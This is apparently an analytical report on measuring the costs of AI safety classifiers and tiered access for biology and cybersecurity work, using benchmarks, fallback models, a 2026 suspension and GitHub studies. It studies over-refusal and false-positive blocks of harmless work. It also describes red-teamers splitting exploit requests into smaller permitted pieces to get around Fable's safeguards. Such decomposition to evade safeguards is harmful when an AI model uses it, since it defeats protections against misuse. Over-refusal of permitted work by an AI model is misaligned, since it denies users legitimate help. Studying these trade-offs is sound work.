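| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Large | Remains, including large credit grants | Remains | The wait for a stronger model |

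### Refused knowledge and removed knowledge

Lifting a refusal gives users access to knowledge already in the model. But developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents from its training data, and switching off a classifier cannot supply that missing knowledge. Unlearning is less clear-cut because, as Wybitul noted, many methods hide knowledge without deleting it. Switching off a classifier would not recover this hidden knowledge, though further training might.

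Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that this has so far proved technically elusive and may damage too many beneficial uses to be practical. An access program can't show the extent of that damage if both tiers run on the same model.

Suppose a vaccine researcher would complete ten analyses a month using a model trained on unfiltered data, with no classifier. With a model trained on filtered data, she would complete six, and adding a classifier would reduce that to five. If the developer uses the filtered model in both tiers, comparing the tiers shows a loss of one analysis a month. The comparison doesn't show the four analyses she loses to filtering, because she loses them in both tiers.

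Measuring those four would take two models, one trained with the sensitive knowledge and one without it. The public would get the model without the knowledge, and vetted users would get the other. Shah and colleagues treat capability removal and restricted access as separate measures, and this pair would combine them. Ideally the models would be the same size and go through the same later training, with harmless text replacing the documents withheld from one of them. Training everything twice would be expensive. A developer could instead train one model on harmless data, copy it, and continue training both copies, giving the sensitive material to only one. The result might differ somewhat from that of filtering the data from the start.

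The developer would also have to test each model with and without the classifier. In the example, the researcher might complete only five analyses even with the fully trained model if the classifier is on, because it would block the requests that need the sensitive knowledge. Filtering would then make no difference to her output with the classifier on, but would reduce it by four analyses with the classifier off. A developer that tested both models only with the classifier on could wrongly conclude that filtering doesn't hinder legitimate users.

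The main argument against building such a pair is the risk of theft. Someone who steals the weights of the fully trained model gets the knowledge that good filtering would have kept out, and can try to strip out the model's refusals. Building that model for vetted users therefore brings back the risk, even if all of those users are honest. A developer that filtered mainly because it feared jailbreaks of its public model might accept this, but one that feared theft probably would not.

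In the relaxed tiers described above, by contrast, Mythos and GPT‑Rosalind‑6 are the same models as their public counterparts, with looser safeguards. The Cyber models and the first GPT‑Rosalind have had extra training, but OpenAI describes it as specialization, not as restoring knowledge it had removed from the public models. Comparing these specialized models with the public ones can show how much the added expertise helps, but not what legitimate users lose through filtering.

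### What users do after a block

How much a user loses when a classifier blocks her request also depends on what she can do next. Suppose a task is worth 10 to her with relaxed access, 7 if a fallback model does it, and 0 if she gets only a refusal. She loses 3 from the same block with the fallback and 10 without it.

A professional who gets a refusal can usually try something else, such as a rival company's model, an open-weight model or a colleague. Her loss is the value of the task with relaxed access minus the value of her best remaining option, after subtracting the time and money that option takes. If the task is worth 10 with relaxed access, and her best remaining option is a colleague who would do it just as well but use up time worth 4, that option is worth 6. She therefore loses 4 rather than the full 10.

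Several of these options may fail at once. Axios reported high refusal rates across the leading models, so a rival's model may well refuse the same request. An open-weight model with its guardrails removed is less likely to refuse, but it may be less capable, and her employer may not let her use it. A colleague with the right skills may be busy, and a volunteer who maintains a project alone has no colleague to ask.

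Anthropic also changed the fallback model for blocked biology requests, from Claude Opus 4.8 in June to the newer and better Opus 5 by August. Blocked cybersecurity requests were still going to Opus 4.8 in November, according to Help Net Security, even when they came from Fable 5.2. Because Fable improved while that fallback stayed the same, each cybersecurity block probably hinders users more than before, although there are fewer blocks.

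Enterprise customers outside the CVP can use the relaxed model indirectly, through Claude Security. A company that only wants its own code scanned may therefore lose very little by staying in the standard tier. If it also employs penetration testers, they still go without help on the tasks Fable refuses.

An estimate may not hold for long, even if the developer doesn't change its safeguards, because the alternatives change. A good new open-weight model could reduce the burden of every refusal within weeks.

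### Which outcome to count

Blocked requests are the easiest outcome to count because developers already log them. Multiplying the share of sessions with a block by the average loss in those sessions gives a rough estimate of the average loss across all sessions. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic said the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. If 5% of sessions each lost 3 points of value, the average loss would be 0.15 points per session. For a penetration tester with blocks in 60% of her sessions and the same loss per blocked session, it would be 1.8 points.

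Fewer blocks do not necessarily mean less lost work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The reduction was mainly in everyday health and educational questions, along with some clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so a drug developer could have lost as much work after the update as before it.

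Block counts also miss people who have stopped asking. A biologist who gives up on Fable after a week of fallbacks produces no more blocks, so the count falls even though she is losing more. Another user might rephrase one request three times before it goes through, adding three blocks to the count but losing only a few minutes.

Time per task includes those minutes and the extra time users spend correcting a fallback model's work. It leaves out tasks that people abandon, unless the researcher records them separately. It can also be misleading if members use their access to take on harder work, because their average time may rise even though they achieve more. Reports of time saved also often compare different models. OpenAI quotes the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, who said GPT‑5.6‑Cyber took less than a day to finish tasks that earlier models had failed to solve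 in weeks of on-and-off work. Some of that improvement may have come from fewer refusals, but some probably came from a better model.

The number of flaws confirmed and fixed is closer to what defenders want, provided everyone counts the same thing. International Business Times Australia reported that GPT‑6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. But according to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch described the 948 as potential issues for which the project had prepared patches. A working exploit confirms a flaw, while a potential issue still needs checking, and a patch only protects systems on which it is installed. CyberScoop reported that all the flaws OpenAI announced had been patched, but the results come from OpenAI, and International Business Times Australia noted that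 independent verification was limited.

Credit grants also affect the count, since finding flaws is expensive. TechCrunch put the cost of the bug hunt at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 issues.

The comparison also depends on how many flaws remain to be found. Help Net Security reports that Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. A team could therefore improve and still fix fewer flaws than it did last year. When members repair shared open-source software, they also leave fewer flaws for ordinary users to find, which makes those users look less productive. A count of fixed flaws also leaves out work such as investigating incidents and writing detection rules, where a good result may be that an attack doesn't succeed.

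In the life sciences, researchers might count completed experiments. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that checking results is more complex and expensive there than in fields such as mathematics. If a lab has the staff and equipment for only 20 experiments a month, good ideas from a model could improve the quality of its experiments without increasing their number.

A better model can also reduce the number of experiments a lab needs. Anthropic had two outside organizations test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to particular targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. At those rates, a lab would have to test about two designs for each success instead of seven to ten. Counting experiments would make that lab look less productive, so successful designs per experiment would be a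 better measure. It takes far longer to learn whether any of those designs leads to a useful medicine. OpenAI says it usually takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from finding a drug target to US approval.

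## What do tests of the same model with and without safeguards show?

A developer can avoid self-selection by running the same model on a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark) instead of comparing users. It runs the model once with safeguards and once without, and grades both sets of answers the same way. Nobody applies for access or receives credits, and the weights are identical, so any difference beyond chance comes from the safeguards.

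Anthropic published such a comparison in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that a model carries out through typed commands, many in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of its attempts and Fable 5.1 in 55.8%. The June models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 45% and 42%. Anthropic's summary table lists about a dozen other results, each with a single score for both configurations.

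### What the five-point gap contains

Fable's 55.8% is partly the work of other models. When a classifier blocked a security task, Claude Opus 4.8 completed it, and when a classifier blocked a biology task, Claude Opus 5 did. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the whole benchmark, so a task that fell back to it still had a fair chance of success. The gap therefore depends on two quantities:

gap = share of attempts blocked × average fall in the success rate on those attempts.

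Anthropic reports the two scores but not the share of attempts blocked, so we can't calculate how much blocks lowered the success rate on the attempts they affected. If blocks affected 10% of attempts, the success rate on those attempts must have fallen by 51 points. If they affected 20%, it fell by about 25. If it fell by only 8.6 points, which is the average difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, blocks must have affected 59% of attempts. The whole gap equals only about three and a half of the 66 tasks, so a few computational biology tasks could account for it.

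Without a fallback, the gap would probably be wider. Suppose the safeguards blocked 20% of attempts, and Mythos would have succeeded in 60.9% of those. If each blocked attempt scored zero, Fable would lose 12.2 points instead of 5.1. Customers who use Fable in their own software have no fallback unless they set one up.

On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, Anthropic did score blocked tasks as zero. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, compared with 39.6% for Opus 5, but there is no Mythos score to compare against, so we can't tell how much the zeros affected the result. Changes in the scoring rule can also distort comparisons between model versions. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 got zero for blocked tasks, while a fallback model completed them for Fable 5.1. That change may account for part of the rise from about 17% for Fable 5 to 31.4%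 for Fable 5.1.

Chance could explain much of the Terminal-Bench gap too. Anthropic made 660 attempts with Mythos 5.1 and 990 with Fable 5.1, and reports a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The 95% range for the gap is therefore roughly 0 to 10 points. The 3-point gap between the June models is too small to distinguish from zero. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Fable 5 scores 44.5%, almost the same as Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.

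Taken at face value, the gap is smaller than the progress Anthropic made in three months. Fable 5.1 with safeguards scored about 11 points higher than Mythos 5 without safeguards, so ordinary customers in September had a better tool for tasks like these than vetted users had in June.

At first, outsiders had little chance to check the gap. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the June launch, reports that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own benchmarks, had tested Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on. Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, although Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the questions for it.

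### Biology and security

Terminal-Bench covers many fields, but safeguards mostly burden biologists and security workers. Anthropic's life-science results include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, but not Fable 5.1. Opus 5 handles Fable's blocked biology requests, so the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is a reasonable estimate of what a user loses when a whole task falls back to Opus 5.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 (%) | Opus 5, the fallback (%) | Difference (points) |
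|---|---|---|---|
| Data puzzles that human experts have solved (BioMysteryBench) | 90.3 | 91.4 | −1.1 |
| Data puzzles that human experts have not solved (BioMysteryBench) | 44.1 | 51.8 | −7.7 |
| Gene activity mapped across tissue (SpatialBench Verified) | 77.6 | 72.5 | +5.1 |
| Gene activity in single cells (SingleCellBench) | 61.9 | 60.6 | +1.3 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations (ProteinGym Hard) | 49.3 | 47.7 | +1.6 |
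| Designing new protein sequences | 46.0 | 42.4 | +3.6 |
| Ranking protein designs for laboratory testing | 49.3 | 48.0 | +1.3 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2 | 65.7 | +3.5 |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2 | 61.1 | +9.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2 | 80.0 | −2.8 |

Mythos 5.1 scores higher than Opus 5 on seven of the ten tests and lower on three. Its average lead is 1.4 points, but this is a rough figure because the tests use different scales. Judging by these scores, a biologist whose request falls back to Opus 5 usually loses little, unless she is troubleshooting a protocol.

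That result also raises doubts about how much the safeguard protects against misuse. Anthropic says it sends these requests to Opus 5 because that model is less capable in biology than Fable and would give a malicious user less help. But the loss to a vaccine researcher and the protection against an attacker both depend on how far Opus 5 falls short. If it does a task almost as well as Mythos, the researcher loses little, but the block also keeps little from the attacker. If Mythos is far better at something the benchmarks don't measure, both the loss and the protection are larger than the table suggests.

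They may well miss something. Anthropic said at the June launch that its scientists had compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred Mythos 5's to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Those Opus models predate Opus 5, and a preference doesn't show how much better the hypotheses were. But proposing good hypotheses is a large part of what researchers do, and it is more open-ended than most of the tasks in the table.

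Anthropic reports no scores for Fable 5.1's security capabilities. The classifiers fired consistently across all the tests, so Fable 5.1's performance was "nearly identical" to that of the fallback model, Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 in June with the fallback off, the model made no progress.

How much a security worker loses depends heavily on the task. Anthropic gave models 50 categories of crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to build exploits. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131. In a test of finding flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least one crash in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5 and probably weaker, so the gap for Fable's users may be wider. With either Opus model, a penetration tester who needs exploits would lose a lot, while a team that only looks for flaws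 would lose much less. Fable 5.1 also lets such a team search source code, though not compiled programs.

Even these comparisons may understate the loss, because the Opus models also have cyber safeguards. If a penetration tester's request falls back from Fable to Opus 4.8, Opus may block it too.

### How often safeguards fire

The total burden also depends on how often blocks happen. Anthropic published its figure, fewer than 5% of sessions, on the day of release, so the "early data" behind it probably came from customers with early access. The customers named in the announcement include a payments company and a trading firm, which have little reason to ask about viruses. Fable was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 at the time, so biologists must have been blocked far more often.

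A rate per session also depends on how long sessions are. In September, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. The fallback model took at least one turn in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns. If each turn had a 1 in 200 chance of a block, a run of 250 turns would have a 71% chance of at least one. So even if every turn carries the same risk, someone who gives Fable a day-long job is much more likely to meet a block than someone who asks a single question.

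Blocks also occur in work that has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Toolathlon consists of 108 tasks in areas such as office work, online sales and data analysis. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on each task three times. Of the 324 attempts, Opus 4.8, the fallback model in this test, partly or fully completed 11, and the classifiers ended four more, for a total of 4.6%. Given the subject matter, most of these blocks were probably false positives. They didn't necessarily lower the score by much, since Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% when it did all the tasks itself without classifiers.

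Anthropic changed the safeguards several times after the launch. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 as a government-ordered suspension ended, announced a new security classifier that blocked one way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, either per request or per session, so programmers couldn't tell whether to expect one more interruption a month or several a day.

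Blocking the technique probably did little harm to defenders, since Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same flaws. Blocking harmless coding requests is a bigger concern. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so a block in the middle of a long coding job could seriously disrupt the work even with a fallback.

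Some blocks on harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In August, Anthropic counted harmless requests within the margin as false positives, but in September it defined false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which seems to exclude the margin. A fall in false positives under the September definition might therefore leave many harmless requests blocked.

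Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, but Anthropic didn't say how common they had been before. If 2% of sessions had a biology fallback before the update, it would have prevented fallbacks in about 1.7% of all sessions, compared with about 0.17% if 0.2% of sessions had one.

Even with the starting rate, the 85% would not show how much less work users lost, because users lose more from some blocks than from others. Suppose that out of 100 fallbacks, 85 are everyday health questions where the user loses 1 unit of value each time, and 15 are drug developers' requests where the user loses 20. The total loss is 385. If an update removes all 85 health fallbacks, the number of fallbacks falls by 85%, but the loss falls by only 22%, to 300. The August update was roughly like this, since Fable kept blocking professional biology.

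In September, Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1 blocked purely defensive security work, which is more informative about defenders than an average over all users. It sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The sample is still biased, because it comes from people who were using Opus for security work. Some of them may have chosen Opus because Fable kept blocking them, and others may have learned to avoid requests that Opus would refuse. The rate also leaves out the users whom blocking could hurt most, because authorized attack testing would presumably not count as purely defensive.

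### Counts by outsiders

In an outside study of defenders' requests, Campbell and colleagues found a 12.2% refusal rate on prompts from a student defense competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT‑4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These differences don't isolate the effect of safeguards, because the study compared different models rather than the same model with and without them. They do suggest that how often a defender met a refusal in 2024 depended a good deal on the developer.

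Avoiding alarming words would not have helped the students much. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But judging from those rates, only about 5% of prompts contained such words, and those prompts accounted for about one refusal in eight. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals statistically. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a method based on the meaning of the whole prompt scored 0.83, while one based on alarming words and claims of authorization scored 0.57.

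The difference between the 12.2% and Fable's 5% doesn't show that safeguards have become lighter, because the first figure is a share of defenders' requests and the second is a share of everyone's sessions. The students also got a refusal or vague advice, whereas most affected Fable users get an answer from another model.

Biologists seem to have no equivalent count. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* mentions users whose harmless requests tripped Fable's safeguards and some whose sessions stopped mid-task, but it doesn't give numbers. The refusal rates for GPT‑Rosalind‑6 and GPT‑6 Astra come from test questions, not from biologists' own requests. A biotechnology company could make its own count fairly easily, because Anthropic returns a reason with a category when a classifier blocks a request from a customer's software. The company could log every biology block and see which projects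 each one affected.

### From test scores to people's work

A benchmark records whether a task succeeded, but a person whose request is blocked can try to recover part of it. The firm Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic, and its results give some idea of how much can be recovered. Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws, which is essentially what OpenAI's example defender wanted done to check a repair. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but when they split the job into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows, they got fixes and tests to verify them.

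A benchmark that requires an exploit would score all of that as failure. For a defender who mainly needed the fix, that score would greatly overstate the loss, since she would have the fix, though she might have spent hours getting it. A defender who needed the exploit, perhaps to convince a client that a flaw was real, would have spent those hours and still not have it.

Software agents that work unattended resemble the benchmark setting more closely than people do. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused request, add context or do the work by hand, while an agent may fail, perhaps without reporting it. For a company that leaves an agent to respond to intrusions overnight, the gap between benchmark scores with and without safeguards on similar tasks could be a fairly good estimate of what it loses.

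In another Anthropic test, six biologists with doctorates used the final version of Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each worked with an expert in language models, and each team had 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests that the model is very useful to biologists, but no team worked with Fable and its fallback. The teams might have done nearly as well with Opus 5, in which case the safeguards would have made little difference to them.

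People can also switch tools or stop asking after a classifier blocks them, whereas a testing program submits all 66 Terminal-Bench tasks regardless of how many are blocked. The benchmark gap therefore doesn't measure the work people complete with other tools or the work they no longer attempt.

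## What have sudden changes in access shown?

Natural experiments can cover work that people choose for themselves, which tests on fixed tasks leave out. The most relevant one began on June 12, 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers, three days after their release.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government acted after learning of a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no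 reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Access came back in stages. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the other members of Project Glasswing, both American and foreign. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, so it may have been one of those members.

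This uneven return could serve as a second comparison, alongside the loss of Fable 5. Anthropic had already selected and admitted both the approved organizations and the waiting ones. The difference in access between the two groups changed on July 1, when the waiting organizations could start using Fable 5.

| Period | Approved US organizations | Waiting organizations | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
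| June 13–25 | Older models | Older models | Only who they are |
| June 26–30 | Mythos 5 | Older models | A better model and looser safeguards |
| From July 1 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Looser safeguards on the same model |

Suppose the approved organizations fixed 20 flaws a week during the full suspension and 26 after Mythos 5 returned in the last days of June. The waiting organizations fixed 15 a week until they got Fable 5 on July 1, and 18 after that. The approved group's gain would exceed the waiting group's by six fixes a week in late June but by only three in July. Looser safeguards would then account for three of the approved group's six extra fixes, and the better model for the other three.

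Several factors would complicate the real comparison. The government chose which organizations got Mythos 5 back first, and if it favored those with the most urgent work, their output might have risen anyway. The July 4 holiday could also have affected output at American organizations. Anthropic's statement that its other models were unaffected implies that Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview. If organizations waiting for Mythos 5 preferred that model to Fable 5 for security work, the July gap would again include a difference between models. The comparison would also need records of when each organization regained access and what it fixed.

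Nobody appears to have published a study of what defenders got done in those weeks, but there is testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt would cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find flaws and test defensive methods. These people knew the work, but they were arguing for a policy, and none of them quantified the loss. Many had also had access to Mythos 5 for at most three days.

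### Programmers who lost Fable 5

Programmers left a better record because much of their work is public. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension to test whether a stronger model helps people finish more work. The study measures the effect of losing a stronger model but not of losing relaxed safeguards, because Fable 5 was the standard tier and had Anthropic's strictest safeguards.

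Hua collected pull requests from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting the change. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to the author's work naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8 and did not appear in the data as Fable users.

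The study divides the period into four phases and leaves out the days just after each switch, when a pull request might contain code written earlier with another model. The table covers the 297 Fable users. The second column counts only pull requests that credit Claude, and the last two count everything these developers proposed.

| Phase in 2026 | Requests naming Fable 5 | Merged within 7 days | Merged within 1 hour |
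|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, May 26–June 9 | – | 92.7% | 73.9% |
| Available, June 9–12 | 82.3% | 94.6% | 76.9% |
| Suspended, June 15–30 | 0.9% | 91.8% | 64.7% |
| Available again, July 2–15 | 26.9% | 90.5% | 60.9% |

The share of requests merged within an hour fell by 12 points at the start of the suspension. It fell by almost four more points after Fable 5 came back, so something other than the loss of Fable 5 was probably pushing it down.

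Difference-in-differences deals with such changes by subtracting what happened to people whose access stayed the same:

effect = (change among Fable users) − (change among Opus users over the same days).

The Fable users' rate of merging pull requests within seven days averaged about 92.6% across the two phases with Fable 5 ((94.6 + 90.5) / 2) and was 91.8% during the suspension, a difference of about 0.8 points. Hua's estimate for the same pull requests, which uses 315 Opus users as a comparison group, is 0.5 points. The small gap between the two figures reflects the Opus users' own change and adjustments for which developers were active in each phase.

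Hua makes these adjustments with a regression, a formula that estimates several influences at once:

Y = developer + day + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + error.

Y is 1 if a pull request was merged within seven days and 0 if it wasn't. The "developer" term captures each person's usual merge rate, and the "day" term captures whatever affected everyone on that date. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark the Fable users' pull requests before the release, in the first three days, and after the return. The suspension is the baseline, so β₁ and β₃ measure how much higher the merge rate was when Fable 5 was available. The main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃.

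That average was 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect, a small loss or a gain of about four points. The average comes from pull requests that credit Claude, because Fable 5 had helped with only a small share of everything the developers proposed. Hua's other figures imply that β₁ was about 0.7 and β₃ about 2.2.

The design depends on the assumption that, without the suspension, the Fable users' merge rate would have changed in the same way as the Opus users' rate. Nobody can check this directly, because the suspension happened. Hua tests it indirectly by comparing the weeks before the release with the suspension. No one had Fable 5 in either period, so the gap between the two groups' rates should have been the same in both. Relative to the Opus users' rate, the Fable users' rate was 2.6 points lower before the release than during the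 suspension, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. That difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the 1.4 points Hua set out to interpret.

Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from −0.1 to +3.7 points. Only one of roughly twenty checks was statistically significant, a gain of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1) when Hua used all pull requests and gave every developer equal weight. With that many checks, one such result could easily arise by chance. Because developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything even when they could, Hua also estimated the effect on each request that did use it at 2.7 points, with a wide interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

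Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer model during five ordinary upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). In six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%). This evidence is weaker in that developers chose whether to switch, but it covers more people and doesn't depend on the unusual weeks of June.

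### Why the programmers' result says little about safeguards

The merge rate had little room to rise, because developers still got about 92% of their pull requests merged without Fable 5. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly means that the developer considered the work done. If Fable 5 wrote cleaner code or saved its users an hour a day, the merge rate would probably not show it.

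Hua did count the pull requests the Fable users opened, and the number didn't fall. They averaged 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward. The study gives no reliable comparison for this count, because the sampled Opus users' activity dropped steeply over the same weeks, partly as a result of how Hua chose them. Some of the Fable users may also have worked harder to make up for the weaker model.

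Another weakness is that few pull requests name a model. Among the Fable users, the share crediting Claude fell from 16.5% in the three days after release to 6.7% during the suspension. If developers moved their easier or harder tasks to another company's tool, the remaining requests would not be comparable with the earlier ones. Hua found no large change in the type of work, judging by titles and description length, but these are rough indicators.

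Fable 5 returned under different conditions from those before its loss, which may have reduced the benefit of getting it back. Many subscribers could use only half of their weekly limit on it until July 7, another new Claude model had come out on June 30, and the new security classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

The study does provide some evidence about the fallback, however. During the suspension, 74.6% of the Fable users' Claude-credited requests named Opus 4.8, which was also Fable 5's fallback model. These developers were roughly like Fable users who always get the fallback. If their merge rate really fell by no more than a few points, an occasional fallback probably makes little difference to whether an ordinary programmer finishes her work. Hua suspects that developers mostly use models for tasks that older ones can already do. The finding is less relevant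 to penetration testers, whose requests Opus 4.8 may also refuse, and to anyone whose work a block interrupts halfway.

Hua's data also show why a change in access imposed from outside is better evidence than a comparison of models developers chose themselves. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, when developers could choose either model, requests naming Opus 4.8, the weaker model, had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the apparent advantage came from who used each model and on which projects.

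### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the block about four weeks later. Two groups of economists and management researchers used the block to study programmers on GitHub. The block removed the whole tool, so they studied a much larger change than a difference in safeguards.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They covered four working days before the block and four after, stopping before the Easter holiday. Their main outcome was whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and on average 23% did. After the block, that share changed by 0.6 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, which is well within the range of chance.

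Less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, unexpectedly became more likely to produce something after they lost ChatGPT. Their chance of doing so rose by 1.9 percentage points, although the 95% interval just includes zero. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code without their realizing it, but also consider the simpler explanation that it had been distracting them. Across all Italian users, the share who closed an issue (a reported bug or other task) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, so the block apparently did some harm to routine work.

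To check that this wasn't just the usual pattern of work in Italy before Easter, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the week before Good Friday in 2022, when there was no block. They found no similar pattern. They also found none when they ran the analysis as if the block had begun a week earlier than it did.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They matched Italians with similar users abroad, then counted new projects, saved code changes and pull requests. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block and returned to its earlier level afterward. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. They found no significant change among more experienced users.

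Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the studies, because software takes weeks to write and a few days may be too short to see the damage. But length can't fully explain the disagreement, because their own weekly estimates show a drop of about 8% in the first week, which covers the same four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, and only about 1% in the third week.

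The two studies also measured output differently. Someone who saves five code changes on Monday instead of ten still counts as active in Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure, but as half as productive in the other study. Kreitmeir and Raschky say their findings broadly held when they used counts instead. The studies also define inexperience differently and use different comparison countries, although Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they dropped each of theirs in turn. It remains unclear which of these differences matters most. Researchers studying the same event disagreed about whether beginners gained or lost, even though they had data on tens of thousands of people, none of whom had chosen the change.

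They also disagree about what the Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither was yet available in Europe. This affects how to read the results, because losing ChatGPT would matter less to people who had a good substitute. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a sudden rise in searches for software that can get around the block by hiding a user's location, so some people they counted as blocked probably still had ChatGPT. Both groups conclude that such evasion would make their estimates smaller than the true effect.

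Studies of this kind may therefore tend to give low estimates. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report productivity gains from AI of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, with generally lower gains in natural experiments. They see this as a sign that organizations find it hard to fit AI into their work. Evasion and substitutes could also help explain the lower gains, and both would affect a study of security workers who suddenly lost relaxed access.

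### Vetting people who study anthrax and Ebola

An older precedent from biology is closer to an access program, because the government restricted who could work with dangerous material. In 1996 Congress required the government to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to set rules for transferring them. Congress tightened the rules after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts that the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could have access to select agents, and that the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 strengthened oversight further.

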